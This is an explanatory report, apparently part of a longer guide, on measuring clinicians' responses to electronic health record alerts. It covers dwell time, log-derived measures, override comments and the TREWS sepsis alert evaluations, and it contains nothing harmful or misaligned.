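An interruptive alert opens by itself, so the useful measure is dwell time, the time between the alert appearing on screen and the clinician responding. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced the measure and tested whether it could be calculated from existing log files. The median dwell time for 25,965 drug-interaction alerts over three years was 8 seconds. Resident physicians, who are still in training, took longer than other prescribers. The ten most frequent alerts had shorter dwell times than alerts that appeared only once.

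*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups over 17 months at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under 3 seconds and 26% in under 2 seconds. In outpatient clinics the shares were 39% and 9%. These times are shorter than the 8-second median but can't be compared with it directly, because the study excluded drug-interaction alerts, which the Duke system could not time accurately. About 96% of the Duke alerts concerned missing data, paperwork or forgotten tasks. The few that concerned patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds.

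Adults read roughly four words a second, so clinicians could not have read many of these alerts in full while they were open. One common Duke alert about a missing dosing weight has 36 words, which would take about 9 seconds to read. Inpatient alerts of that category stayed open for a median of 2.1 seconds. But a doctor who has seen the alert before needs only the first few words to recognise it, and Elias and colleagues accept that some clinicians may have understood alerts they closed quickly.

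One study measured how dwell time changed as clinicians became familiar with a new alert. The alert told outpatient clinicians that a patient's blood pressure was uncontrolled and required them to choose or type a response. Median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months, fell to 6 seconds in the third and then stayed there. A hospital that starts measuring at launch can see dwell time settle and notice a later drop, but it would have no such baseline if it started a year later.

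Longer dwell times don't necessarily mean more careful reading. Inpatient clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert with one click and 7.1 seconds when they had to type an answer or pick one from a menu, but some of the extra time went on typing and scrolling. If dwell time triples after a hospital adds a mandatory reason box, the increase alone doesn't show that clinicians are thinking harder about the patient.

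A time stamp can't show that a clinician was thinking about an alert, since they may have spent those seconds thinking about something else. The name of a related measure, "think time", therefore implies too much. Schreiber, Gregoire and colleagues (2017), in *Think time*, analysed clinicians' behaviour after a reduction in drug-interaction alerts. Chaparro, Beus and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Decision Support Stewardship*, list think time and dwell time as measures of the burden that alerts place on staff, which is safer than treating them as evidence of thought.

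Total time spent on alerts needs careful interpretation, even as a measure of burden. Valley Children's, a paediatric hospital, cut the time its staff spent on alerts by 55%, according to Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026). If the number of alerts fell by 52% over the same period, the average time per alert fell by about 6% (0.45 ÷ 0.48 = 0.94). Removing alerts saved time, but there is no sign in these figures that staff read the remaining ones for longer. The hospital says the alerts it kept are much more informative, which may be true even if clinicians read them just as quickly.

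Average handling time can also mix different kinds of response. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* calculated it separately for visits in which a clinician completed the alert's task and visits in which the clinician postponed it. This makes sense for any alert with a "later" button, because a rise in quick postponements would otherwise lower the average and could look like greater efficiency.

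### Checking the evidence before responding

Software can log some of what clinicians do to check an alert. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed logs from the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, in which 120 medical students used a simulated system to prescribe drugs for fictional patients. Each patient's drug list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software logged which entries the students opened in a built-in drug reference and how long they kept each one open.

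Every student worked through some cases without alerts and some with correct ones. In other cases, the software missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. These false warnings appeared 227 times, and students opened the reference entry for the safe drug in 111 of those cases. They wrongly left the drug out in 46% of the cases where they opened the entry and in 83% of those where they did not.

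The software also influenced where students looked. Without alerts, they opened the entry for the dangerous drug 47% of the time. When the software had missed that drug and flagged another, they opened it 15% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that alerts reduced checking, because the same students worked under both conditions and the researchers rotated the cases between conditions. It is less certain that opening the entry helped students avoid the error, because they chose whether to look, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious.

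Nearly half of the students who opened an entry contradicting the false alert still followed the alert. Time spent reading was only slightly more informative. Among students who opened references while the software was wrong, those who followed the false alert spent an average of 23.6% of their task time on the references, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. This difference between averages is too small to show whether a particular student understood a particular page.

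A hospital could count the same kind of checking if its drug reference or guideline is part of the record system, but it should expect its figures to differ from those of students who had no other patients waiting. A doctor who looks up the drug on a phone or asks a pharmacist leaves no log entry, so an analyst would wrongly count that doctor as not having checked.

### Log studies of predictive alerts

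Dwell time should be measurable for many predictive alerts, since Amusa and colleagues found that interruptive pop-ups were the most common form of alert in real-world deployments of prediction models. But published log studies of these alerts seem to be scarce, and they tend to measure what happens after an alert and rarely whether anyone read it.

*A Clinical AI-Based System (MoodMon) for Affective Disorders* describes a system that alerts psychiatrists to possible changes in patients with mood disorders. Its developers counted how many alerts the software generated, how many it sent and how many clinicians assessed, and measured the time from an alert to contact with the patient. Over 16 months, 1,069 of 1,754 consultations (61%) followed from an alert, directly or indirectly. This shows that the alerts generated a lot of work, but it is a share of consultations, not the share of alerts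 that led to contact.

The trial plan in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* is closer to what a hospital would need. The researchers will test a machine-learning alert for the risk of opioid overdose alongside an older alert for the same risk. They plan to report how often each alert fires, how often clinicians override it and whether clinicians order naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. They will also interview clinicians and study override comments. Running both alerts together allows a comparison, but a clinician who has just seen one may respond differently to the other.

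*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports log data on how long clinicians spent reviewing records before and after they received an AI tool that summarises earlier visits. The average fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear fall would have been ambiguous, because the summaries might have saved clinicians work or led them to check the record less. Five of the 22 clinicians had incomplete data because they saw too few patients in some months to meet the vendor's reporting threshold. Similar thresholds could exclude part-time staff from a hospital's monitoring, although they may be the least familiar with an alert.

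### From log entries to measures

The invented extract below follows one non-interruptive alert, which warns that a patient may deteriorate. The doctor can leave the alert open while looking at other parts of the chart.

| Time | Account | Workstation | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System | – | Alert delivered to Dr Adams |
| 14:09:40 | Dr Adams | Office 3 | Alert opened |
| 14:09:58 | Dr Adams | Office 3 | Vital signs opened |
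| 14:10:31 | Dr Adams | Office 3 | Laboratory results opened |
| 14:11:15 | Dr Adams | Office 3 | Alert brought back to the front |
| 14:11:22 | Dr Adams | Office 3 | Response selected: "Will assess patient" |
| 14:13:08 | Dr Adams | Office 3 | Laxative renewed |
| 14:26:05 | Dr Adams | Ward B | Blood lactate test ordered |

An analyst can derive four measures from these rows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
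|---|---|---|
| Time to opening | 14:09:40 − 14:02:10 | 7 min 30 s |
| Dwell time | 14:11:22 − 14:09:40 | 1 min 42 s |
| Chart sections viewed before the response | Entries between opening and response | Vital signs (33 s), laboratory results (44 s) |
| Time from response to next relevant order | 14:26:05 − 14:11:22 | 14 min 43 s |

Each measure depends on how it is defined. The alert was at the front of the screen for 25 of the 102 seconds of dwell time, and Dr Adams spent the rest looking at the chart. An analyst studying reading should use the 25 seconds. Some systems record when a window opens and closes but not whether another window covers it. *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* describes a program that detects the dominant window, which was written to collect dwell times from a hospital's own ordering system.

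The next order of any kind came 1 minute 46 seconds after the response, but it was for a laxative. The hospital should therefore write down which orders count as relevant before anyone looks at the data. For a deterioration alert, the list might include a lactate test (a high result can mean the tissues are short of oxygen), blood cultures, fluids and a request for the rapid response team. If analysts draw up the list afterwards, they will be tempted to include whatever the doctors ordered.

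Checks for follow-up actions also need a time limit. Chaparro and colleagues describe checking whether the intended action took place within an hour of the alert, and Dr Adams's lactate order would meet that limit. A longer limit includes slower responses, but also more orders that clinicians would have placed anyway. The hospital could estimate that background rate by running the same calculation on alerts from a shadow-mode period.

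Sometimes the software can link an action to an alert without relying on timing. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease and identified the orders that clinicians placed and signed from the alert window. This link is much more reliable than one based on timing, but the method misses a clinician who closes the window and orders the same drug from the usual menu.

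Other systems display an alert until the problem goes away. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* proposes treating the disappearance of such an alert as a sign that someone resolved it. By that measure, 6,413 of 11,428 alerts (56%) were resolved. The researchers excluded alerts for one-time prescriptions and alerts that first appeared on the day of discharge, many of which would have disappeared without any decision. Some of the alerts counted as resolved may still have disappeared because a course of treatment ended.

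### A two-second dismissal

Suppose the log shows a doctor closing an interruptive sepsis alert after two seconds. She may have clicked by reflex, or she may have examined the patient ten minutes earlier, started antibiotics and recognised the alert from its title.

Fast decisions can involve expertise. Alissa Russ-Jara of Purdue University and her team interviewed clinicians about drug-interaction alerts. In a statement quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Study Leads to Recommendations for Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Design*, she said that many were surprised by "how much nuance went into their own decision". These accounts call for some caution, because people explaining a quick decision in an hour-long interview may add reasons they did not have at the time. Other entries in the log provide evidence that doesn't depend on memory.

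| Further log evidence | More likely with a reflex click | More likely with an expert who already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Chart views in the previous 30 minutes | The doctor had not opened this patient's recent results | The doctor had viewed the vital signs and laboratory results |
| Orders before the alert | No treatment or tests for sepsis | Blood cultures or antibiotics already ordered |
| Earlier alerts for this patient | None, or all closed just as fast | An earlier one stayed open longer, with chart views |
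| Other alerts at the same time | Several different alerts closed within seconds | The doctor paused over some of them |
| The next hour | The doctor returns and reverses the decision | Orders consistent with a plan already under way |

Orders placed before the alert are probably the most useful of these, because they show that someone had already recognised the problem. Chart views are weaker evidence. Many doctors open the vital signs of every patient on their list, and a doctor who saw them might still have missed what they meant.

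A larger sample makes it easier to distinguish reflex from recognition. Suppose a doctor has received 100 false sepsis alerts and 25 correct ones, and closed 90 of the false alerts in under two seconds but only 5 of the correct ones. She must be recognising something about the alert or the patient, even if she could not explain it. If she had closed 90% of both groups in under two seconds, reflex would be the more likely explanation, unless she had already begun treating the patients whose alerts were correct. Reviewers still have to check charts to decide which alerts were correct, though the logs can reduce the number of charts they need to check.

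### Idle screens, shared computers and conversations

Dwell time includes any time the clinician spends away from the screen while the alert is open. The longest in the data from McDaniel and colleagues was 4,913 seconds, or about 82 minutes, which is far longer than anyone would spend reading a drug-interaction alert. One such value can distort the mean. If a doctor closes 99 alerts in 3 seconds each and leaves one open for 4,913, the mean is 52 seconds, while the median is still 3. The Duke researchers excluded any alert that stayed open for more than 10 minutes. That cut-off removes the most extreme values, but a nine-minute phone call would still count as time spent on the alert. A hospital should report medians and the number of alerts it excluded. If its system records screen locks or mouse movement, it can also use these to identify idle periods.

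If one nurse walks away from a shared workstation without logging out and a colleague closes the next alert, the log attributes the response to the first nurse. Analysts can look for signs of this, such as an account that is active on two wards at once or after the end of a shift. The location field can also be wrong. In a study of nearly 2 million orders, the location that users chose at login matched the patient's location more than 95% of the time for nurses but only 55% of the time for resident physicians. Users seldom updated the field when they moved between patients. A hospital that sorted alerts by login location would therefore assign many residents' responses to the wrong ward.

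Conversations between staff can lengthen or shorten the time an alert stays on screen. A junior doctor may read an alert aloud on a ward round and wait while the consultant thinks about it, so the log shows a long dwell time under the junior doctor's name for the consultant's decision. Or a doctor may close an alert at once because a nurse had already told them about the patient's falling blood pressure. The log records neither conversation. A short note in the chart would help, but staff won't write one for every alert.

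Clinicians can also overlook a non-interruptive alert while it is on the screen. In the usability test reported in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice such an alert, and the testers had to direct them to it. A log would have shown the alert on display for all 12, so display time is poor evidence of attention unless the clinician also clicks on the alert.

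### Checking log measures against direct observation

Hospitals can measure these errors by watching a sample of clinicians at work. The simulated patients in Massachusetts are a good first step because they confirm that each log code means what the analyst thinks it means, but they can't show whether a busy doctor read an alert.

An observer with a clock synchronised to the log could note when each alert appears, whether the clinician seems to look at it, who else is present and what they say. A clinician can look at an alert without reading it, so the observer should also ask what it was about soon after the clinician responds. A clinician who can name the drug or the risk has taken in at least that much. The questions will make clinicians more attentive to later alerts, so it is better to ask about only one or two alerts in a session.

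The hospital can then test a rule such as "an alert closed in under two seconds was not read". Suppose observers ask clinicians what 200 alerts were about. The clinicians had closed 80 in under two seconds and could not describe 50 of those. They had kept the other 120 open for longer and could not describe 20 of those.

| | Could not describe the alert | Could describe the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
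| Closed in under two seconds | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Stayed open longer | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The rule would estimate that clinicians left 40% of alerts unread (80 ÷ 200), which is close to the observed 35% (70 ÷ 200). But 30 of the 80 alerts it flagged as unread would have been read. A hospital with these results could use the rule to track a ward's unread rate from month to month, as long as it repeated the observations after any change to the alert, but it should not use the rule to tell an individual doctor that she ignored a warning.

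## Override comments: telling a misread alert from a faulty one

A log can record that a doctor closed an alert in two seconds, but not why. Many record systems let clinicians type a comment when they override an alert, and some also offer a link for feedback on the alert. These comments can help a hospital distinguish an alert that misfired from one that a clinician misread, although someone usually has to check the chart to tell which happened.

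Two large hospital groups, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, have collected comments in both ways. As *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (2022) describes, they put a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on their alerts. Clicking a face opened a window for a comment, which went straight to the informatics team, the staff who build and maintain the alerts. Each night the teams also gathered the comments that clinicians had typed while overriding alerts. Between January 2019 and June 2022 the rating tool brought in 2,639 comments and the override boxes 623,270. (The paper calls this a 30-month period, but its dates span 41 months.)

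The teams investigated every comment from the rating tool by reading the chart, testing the alert's logic and, where necessary, contacting the user. There were many more override comments, but they were less useful because clinicians often used the box for notes about the patient. The study excluded medication warnings and predictive models, for which the hospitals had no equivalent feedback tools, so its lessons apply only indirectly to predictive alerts.

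### Four alerts that users complained about

One site had an alert for anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressants that can interact with drugs used in anaesthesia. While preparing an information sheet, staff made the alert fire for every adult so that it would be easier to take a screenshot, and the change went live by mistake. Users began sending negative ratings within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with about 1.5 a day since the fix. Reports of the error made to the help desk took much longer to reach the team.

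A second alert warned anaesthetists that a patient having coronary bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in the previous 24 hours. One user overrode it and wrote that the patient "already received beta blocker". The chart showed two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker that was missing from the alert's drug list. After the team added carvedilol, the alert fired 97% less often. Without the comment, the override would have looked like a doctor ignoring a safety warning.

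The third case involved eight sepsis alerts. Clinicians kept writing that their patients were not septic and that they didn't understand why the alerts were firing. The team decided the main problem was missing information and rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each one. The new versions fired as often as the old ones, but clinicians reportedly preferred them. The alerts also covered patients who were only starting to develop sepsis, so some clinicians may have correctly judged that a patient was not septic but misread what the alert meant. The team did not test whether clinicians understood the new text better.

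The fourth alert prompted doctors to restore a patient's "Primary Team" whenever someone had removed it from the record. A user at a small community hospital wrote that the alert was unhelpful. The team learned that this hospital did not assign patients to primary teams, so the alert had been firing for every patient there. The team switched it off there with the agreement of the hospital's leaders.

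The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often a comment leads to a repair. The researchers also classified a random sample of 200 comments. The most common complaints were that the alert should not have fired or did not give enough information, followed by complaints that it went to the wrong person.

### Finding faulty rules through angry comments

The Boston group's daily review grew out of a chance discovery by a student researcher, who noticed while reading override comments that some sounded furious. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts at Partners HealthCare, as the group was then called.

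Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She called a rule broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to that logic. If the logic worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart, she classed the rule as improvable. A second reviewer checked the findings for each rule.

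Sixty-two rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were not broken. One broken rule was meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking digoxin. A user wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", which is a normal level. The rule had been firing whenever the potassium field contained text such as "hemolyzed", a laboratory's note that a blood sample is damaged. Correcting this cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule reminded clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, even when patients used it only as eye drops.

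These results show that comments can uncover many faults, but they reveal less about how serious the faults are, because a rule counted as broken whether it misfired once or every time. The study also can't show how often clinicians misread alerts, because the reviewers looked only for faults in the rules. Some comments on the 45 sound rules may have come from clinicians who had misunderstood those rules.

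Aaron and colleagues also tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that a team with little time could start with the rules most likely to be faulty. If the rules had been in random order, about 12 or 13 of the first 20 would have been faulty.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the first 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggest annoyance | 16 |
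| Share of comments that a trained classifier marked as worth investigating | 17 |

The tone of the comments was fairly informative about whether a rule was faulty, but the number of comments was not. The researchers built the word list partly by searching their own hospitals' comments, so it may work less well elsewhere.

### Sorting comments into four groups

A team that wants to monitor clinicians as well as alerts can sort comments into four groups. The invented examples below concern an alert warning that a ward patient may deteriorate within the next 12 hours.

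| Group | Invented comment | What the team should check next |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is wrong | "Resp rate of 61 is a typo, it's 16." | Find the original reading and recalculate the score with the right value. Search for other alerts that fired on implausible readings. |
| The alert is right but badly timed or sent to the wrong person | "I only came to see her knee. Tell the ward team." | Find out whether the ward doctor also received the alert, and when. If not, contact the ward at once and then correct the routing. |
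| The clinician has a sound reason | "Pulse is up from the nebuliser. Examined her, rechecking hourly." | Confirm that the nebuliser came before the rise in pulse, that other readings don't suggest a second cause, and that staff did the hourly checks. |
| The comment shows a misunderstanding | "False alarm, her obs are normal now." | Ask the clinician what the alert was warning about. Look for similar comments from other people, and check on the patient if the 12 hours have not passed. |

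The second comment is also a safety risk, because the clinician who wrote it may assume someone will pass it on. In Boston and Nashville, clinicians sometimes responded to an alert about metal implants and MRI scans with comments such as "please discuss with patient". The software did not send these comments to the radiology staff, and the informatics team saw them only the next day.

It makes sense to check for the four explanations in the order of the table. Staff can test the data and the logic fairly objectively, and the audit log shows who received the alert and when. Judging the clinician's reason takes a chart review. A misunderstanding is the hardest to establish, because a short comment may leave out what the clinician knew. The clinician who wrote "False alarm, her obs are normal now" may have understood the 12-hour warning but not written down the rest of their reasoning.

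A clinician who responds to a predictive alert with "patient is fine" will often be right, but that doesn't mean the model has malfunctioned, since the hospital accepted some false alerts when it set the threshold. The first group should therefore include only faults such as wrong data, a miscalculated score or a type of patient for whom the model is regularly wrong.

Some override comments show both a faulty alert and a misunderstanding by the clinician. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medications that fires when physicians mistakenly start checking the list before the pharmacists have finished their part. The alert is badly timed, and the physician has misunderstood the order of work. A conversation may be enough when one clinician misunderstands an alert, but the team should probably rewrite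 an alert that twenty clinicians misunderstand in the same way.

Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, use a more detailed scheme of six broad categories with 28 subcategories, including poor evidence, patients' preferences and recommendations that are not feasible. None of the six broad categories is for clinicians who misunderstood the alert. This is understandable because the scheme is based on the reasons people give, and people who have misread an alert don't know it.

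A plausible override comment can also hide the real reason for the override. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Altitude, describes a hypothetical nurse practitioner who agrees that a patient should have a certain heart failure drug but has never started anyone on it. He overrides the recommendation and refers the patient to a cardiologist. If he wrote "referred to cardiology", a reviewer would probably accept the reason and miss his need for training.

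### Preset reasons

Many hospitals ask clinicians to pick an override reason from a list, which is easier to count than free text. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the lists at ten American sites, where clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts in 2016. The lists had between 3 and 100 reasons. Clinicians chose a reason unrelated to drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", 84,911 times, or in about 4% of the overrides with a reason. The share of careless choices is probably higher, because a careless click on a plausible reason looks the same as a considered one.

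Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the first reason on the list, or a random one, to get on with their work. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. A hospital could test it by changing the order of the list for a month and checking whether users picked the new first reason more often than before.

Some preset reasons are too vague to show whether the clinician misread the alert or the alert was faulty. At the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, prescribers gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which records only that the override happened. Reasons that state a planned action are more useful because staff can check whether it was done. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the most common reason for overriding a high blood pressure alert was "will repeat the blood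 pressure measurement", and the record should show whether a second reading followed.

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) provides the most direct evidence here on whether clinicians who call an alert wrong are correct, because it compared a preset override reason with patients' charts. It covers 93 intensive care overrides for which prescribers had chosen "Inaccurate warning". Reviewers judged 61 (66%) appropriate: 40 of 48 for allergies, 21 of 30 for doses, and none of the 15 for drug interactions.

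The other 32 overrides may not have been misreadings. The reviewers counted an interaction alert as accurate if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely, so almost all interaction alerts would count as accurate. Some prescribers may have meant that the risk was real but acceptable in a closely monitored patient, but they could not explain this because the software did not accept comments from anyone who had picked a preset reason. Excluding the interaction alerts, prescribers were wrong in 17 of 78 cases (22%).

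Even a correct complaint may not get the error fixed. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries while the patients were in intensive care, so most of the mistaken entries would have kept triggering alerts for the next prescriber.

### Silence and annoyance

Most alerts receive no comment, so a hospital can't treat the lack of comments as a sign that clinicians are satisfied or have understood the alerts. In the Boston and Nashville study, users left one comment through the rating tool for about every 18,000 alerts, and one override comment for about every 76. At Partners HealthCare, more than half of the rules that fired had fewer than ten comments in almost two years. In Riyadh, prescribers typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

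Annoyed users also seem more likely to leave comments, though the evidence is indirect. In Boston, 59% of ratings were negative, compared with 80% in Nashville, where the tool was designed to keep a rating only if the user also wrote a comment. But the two groups had different alerts and staff, and nobody measured the opinions of clinicians who didn't comment. If the pattern is real, searching comments for angry words will find the alerts that irritate people most but miss clinicians who repeatedly misread a warning without getting annoyed.

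Override comments are an especially poor way to detect over-reliance, because a clinician who follows a wrong alert leaves no override comment. Singh and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking critically about them. That clinician would leave few comments, so a team reading only comments might never notice the over-reliance.

### Reading the comments by machine

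Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day on override comments and up to 30 minutes more on cases that need clinical review. At the volume it reported, an hour would allow about eight seconds per comment, so software that picked out the important ones would be valuable.

In an early attempt at Partners HealthCare, a reviewer labelled ten comments from each rule as worth investigating or not, and the classifier learned which words and word pairs went with each label. It did only slightly better than the word list and took much more work to set up. The comments averaged just 25 characters, and the team decided to read them all instead.

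Language models can summarise comments without such labelling. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to group the reasons given in 3,919 comments on eight Vanderbilt alerts. Two physicians independently summarised the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the physicians' for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and the same for accuracy (4.5). The researchers also claim an advantage in usefulness in their abstract, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the difference was not statistically significant by their own threshold.

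One physician had misread comments in which several clinicians described a patient as "ambulatory". They meant that the patient could walk and so had less need of treatment to prevent blood clots, but the physician thought the patient was in an outpatient clinic. GPT-4 interpreted the word correctly. The researchers estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17. They did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts.

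A summary is useful for finding common complaints but can hide a misunderstanding. One of the eight alerts reported a high score on a scale that hospitals use to spot children who may be deteriorating. GPT-4 listed "Patient's current condition is stable or at baseline" among the reasons for overriding it. That heading could cover both a nurse who had examined the child and knew the score was usual for him and one who thought a child who looked stable could not be at risk. Telling the two apart would require reading the individual charts and perhaps asking the nurses.

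There seem to be no published tests of software that sorts override comments by cause, even from 2025 and 2026. Singh and colleagues propose inferring the cause from patterns in clinicians' overrides, but have not yet reported a validation. A hospital that wants to try a newer language model could have two reviewers sort several hundred comments into the four groups, using the patients' charts, and compare the model's answers with theirs. It should report results for each group separately, because a model that missed every misunderstanding could still score well overall if few comments showed one.

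## Sepsis prediction alerts at Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania

Override comments cover only a fraction of alerts, so a hospital can get fuller evidence by asking clinicians to judge every alert. The Johns Hopkins Health System did this at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model that warns of sepsis. Providers (physicians and staff such as nurse practitioners who can also diagnose and prescribe) recorded judgements on more than 28,000 hospital visits. At the University of Pennsylvania, researchers surveyed clinicians about a similar alert and asked whether it had changed their minds, though the survey covered far fewer cases.

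### The TREWS evaluation page

TREWS estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. When the risk is high enough, a non-interruptive alert appears as an icon in the provider's patient list. Clicking the icon opens a page in the patient's chart with the reasons for the alert, the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, and the status of any sepsis treatment. The provider can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The same page has a section for ordering treatment. A nurse can also screen the alert first and pass it on if the patient shows signs of a new or worsening infection or seems confused.

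The page lists the measurements that went into the model, with a star beside the most important ones. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) explains that the developers chose the starred measurements by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. A star therefore means that a value had a large effect on the score, but a provider could easily take it to mean that the value is dangerous in itself or explains why the patient is ill.

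The design separates three things that one click often combines: whether the provider evaluated the alert, whether the provider believes the patient has sepsis, and what treatment the provider orders. A hospital can therefore distinguish a provider who looked at an alert and disagreed with it from one who ignored it, which it could not do from an ordinary override.

### How many alerts providers evaluated and confirmed

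*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed two years of these records, from April 2018 to March 2020. The journal version appeared in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. The researchers later applied sepsis criteria to the records and identified 9,805 visits with sepsis, of which TREWS had flagged 8,033 (82%). The other 1,772 visits had no alert to evaluate, so the response figures exclude them.

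The table counts each flagged visit once. An evaluation means that a provider either confirmed or dismissed the alert.

| Time since the alert | Evaluated, all flagged visits | Share of those confirmed | Evaluated, visits with sepsis | Share of those confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 53% | 37% | 54% | 73% |
| Within 3 hours | 73% | 37% | 74% | 73% |
| Within 6 hours | 79% | 37% | 81% | 72% |
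| At any time | 89% | 38% | 95% | 71% |

The 89% evaluation rate is high for a non-interruptive alert. Henry and colleagues cite earlier systems in which clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. But the 89% includes evaluations entered at any time, and one entered the next day is of little use to a patient with sepsis. The 73% within three hours is a better measure of whether the alert worked as intended.

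Providers entered 3,223 evaluations more than six hours after the alert, and 35% of these concerned patients with sepsis, compared with 26% of the evaluations entered in the first hour. Another possible reason for late evaluations is that some providers went back to an alert once the patient had become obviously ill. If a hospital counted those evaluations as uptake, it would credit the alert with something the provider had noticed without it.

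An evaluation does not prove that the provider read the page, and the log omits providers who saw the icon, examined the patient and started treatment without entering anything. Henry and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the evaluations a strong proxy because providers entered them for the vast majority of alerts.

Providers confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This figure measures how often providers agreed with the alerts, although Henry and colleagues treat it as evidence that the alerts were precise. About 25% of flagged visits (8,033 of 31,591) met the researchers' own criteria for sepsis. Readers can use the published counts to compare the providers' judgements with those criteria.

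| | Sepsis by the researchers' criteria | No sepsis by those criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 |
| Total evaluated | 7,603 | 20,640 |

Among the alerts that providers evaluated, M (the share of correct alerts dismissed) is 29% (2,215 ÷ 7,603). F (the share of false alerts followed) is 25% (5,256 ÷ 20,640), if confirming an alert counts as following it. Providers were not answering at random, since they confirmed 71% of correct alerts but only 25% of false ones. Still, almost half of their confirmations were for patients who did not meet the criteria for sepsis. This could mean that providers often relied too heavily on the alerts, or that the criteria were wrong about many of these patients.

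The counts are too small to judge most providers individually. The 1,965 providers who entered at least one evaluation averaged about 14 visits each over the two years, of which about four involved sepsis. A provider who dismissed two of four correct alerts might have poor judgement or might have had two difficult patients.

### Factors linked to timely evaluation and wrongful dismissal

To find out when providers responded promptly, the researchers looked at 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared but received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. Providers evaluated 3,035 of these alerts within three hours. To study wrongful dismissals, the researchers narrowed the group to 2,463 patients whose alerts were evaluated promptly and who received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to a hospice or another hospital. Providers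 had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%).

The ratios below are adjusted for the other factors. A ratio of 0.47 means that the outcome was a little less than half as likely when the factor was present. A dash means no statistically clear difference.

| Factor | Evaluation within three hours | Dismissal despite sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider worked in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Provider had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
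| Patient was over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Patient was severely ill in general | – | 1.46 |
| Patient had few typical signs of sepsis | – | 1.28 |
| Unit had received many alerts in the past 24 hours | 0.94 | – |
| Alert appeared between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | – | 1.20 |
| Alert appeared between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | – | 1.19 |

Every patient in this analysis had sepsis, so the strong emergency department figures don't show whether emergency providers had better judgement or were just more willing to confirm alerts. A department that confirmed every alert without reading it would have even better figures, because it would never dismiss a correct one. To distinguish the two explanations, a hospital would also need to know how often providers confirmed false alerts. Henry and colleagues mention that emergency departments put more emphasis on following a standard sepsis protocol, which could improve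 judgement or make providers more willing to confirm.

The figures for recent experience have a similar weakness. The researchers counted providers as experienced if they had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days, so one of their findings is that people who had recently used the page were likely to use it again. The researchers suggest letting staff practise on simulated alerts, which might help, but providers who already liked the system would produce the same pattern with or without practice.

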